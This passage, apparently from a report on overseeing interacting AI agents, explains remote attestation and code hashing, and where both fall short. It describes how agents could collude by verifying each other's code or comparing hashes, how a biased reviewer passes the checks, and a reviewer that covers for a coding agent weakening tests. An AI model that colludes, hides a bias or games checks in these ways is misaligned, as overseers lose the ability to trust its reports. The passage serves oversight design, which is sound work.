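1. The chip calculates a hash of the software it loads.
2. The overseer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
4. The overseer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the approved one.

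Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the code loaded onto it, can help an auditor check that the code they read is the code that runs. It fails if the chip's manufacturer is dishonest or somebody extracts the signing key, which researchers have done with some chips.

Neither method shows that the approved program is harmless. If training gave a reviewer a tendency to favour agent 7, that tendency is in the approved weights, and both checks will still pass. The checks also don't show that the program received honest information, or that no other program is running elsewhere and passing messages.

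Both methods could also help agents collude. Attestation could assure an agent that a program it received in a message really controls what happens. Two agents could also compare hashes to learn whether they run the same program, which is all CliqueBot needs to decide whether to cooperate. The overseer therefore has to control who can request these proofs and keep agents from requesting them about one another.

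### When agents should see more of each other

Preventing agents from inspecting each other also blocks cooperation that people want. In the off-switch example, two countries' AI systems could both safely wait for human approval if each could verify that the other would. Duclaux and colleagues point out that reading a partner's code lets a program cooperate without exposing itself to exploitation, which is as useful for honest partners as for colluders.

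Agents also make mistakes when they share too little about the work itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The agents in AI Village might have stopped looking for their contact list if the empty file had a label identifying the agent that created it and the evidence that agent used.

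An overseer can fairly freely tell agents what a date means or where a file came from, because this does little to help them predict whether another agent would keep a secret. The overseer has more reason to withhold an agent's model family, its prompt and the conditions under which it reports others.

The two countries' systems need this more sensitive kind of information, since each has to know what the other will do. A trusted inspector could examine both and tell each only that the other waits for approval. Reid and colleagues describe a similar idea for payments, in which an agent proves that it has enough money without revealing its balance. The inspector would have to choose carefully what to certify. Certifying that the reviewer always reports weakened tests would give the coding agent a reason not to weaken them, but certifying that the reviewer stays silent whenever the coding agent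 does would assure the coding agent that it can collude.
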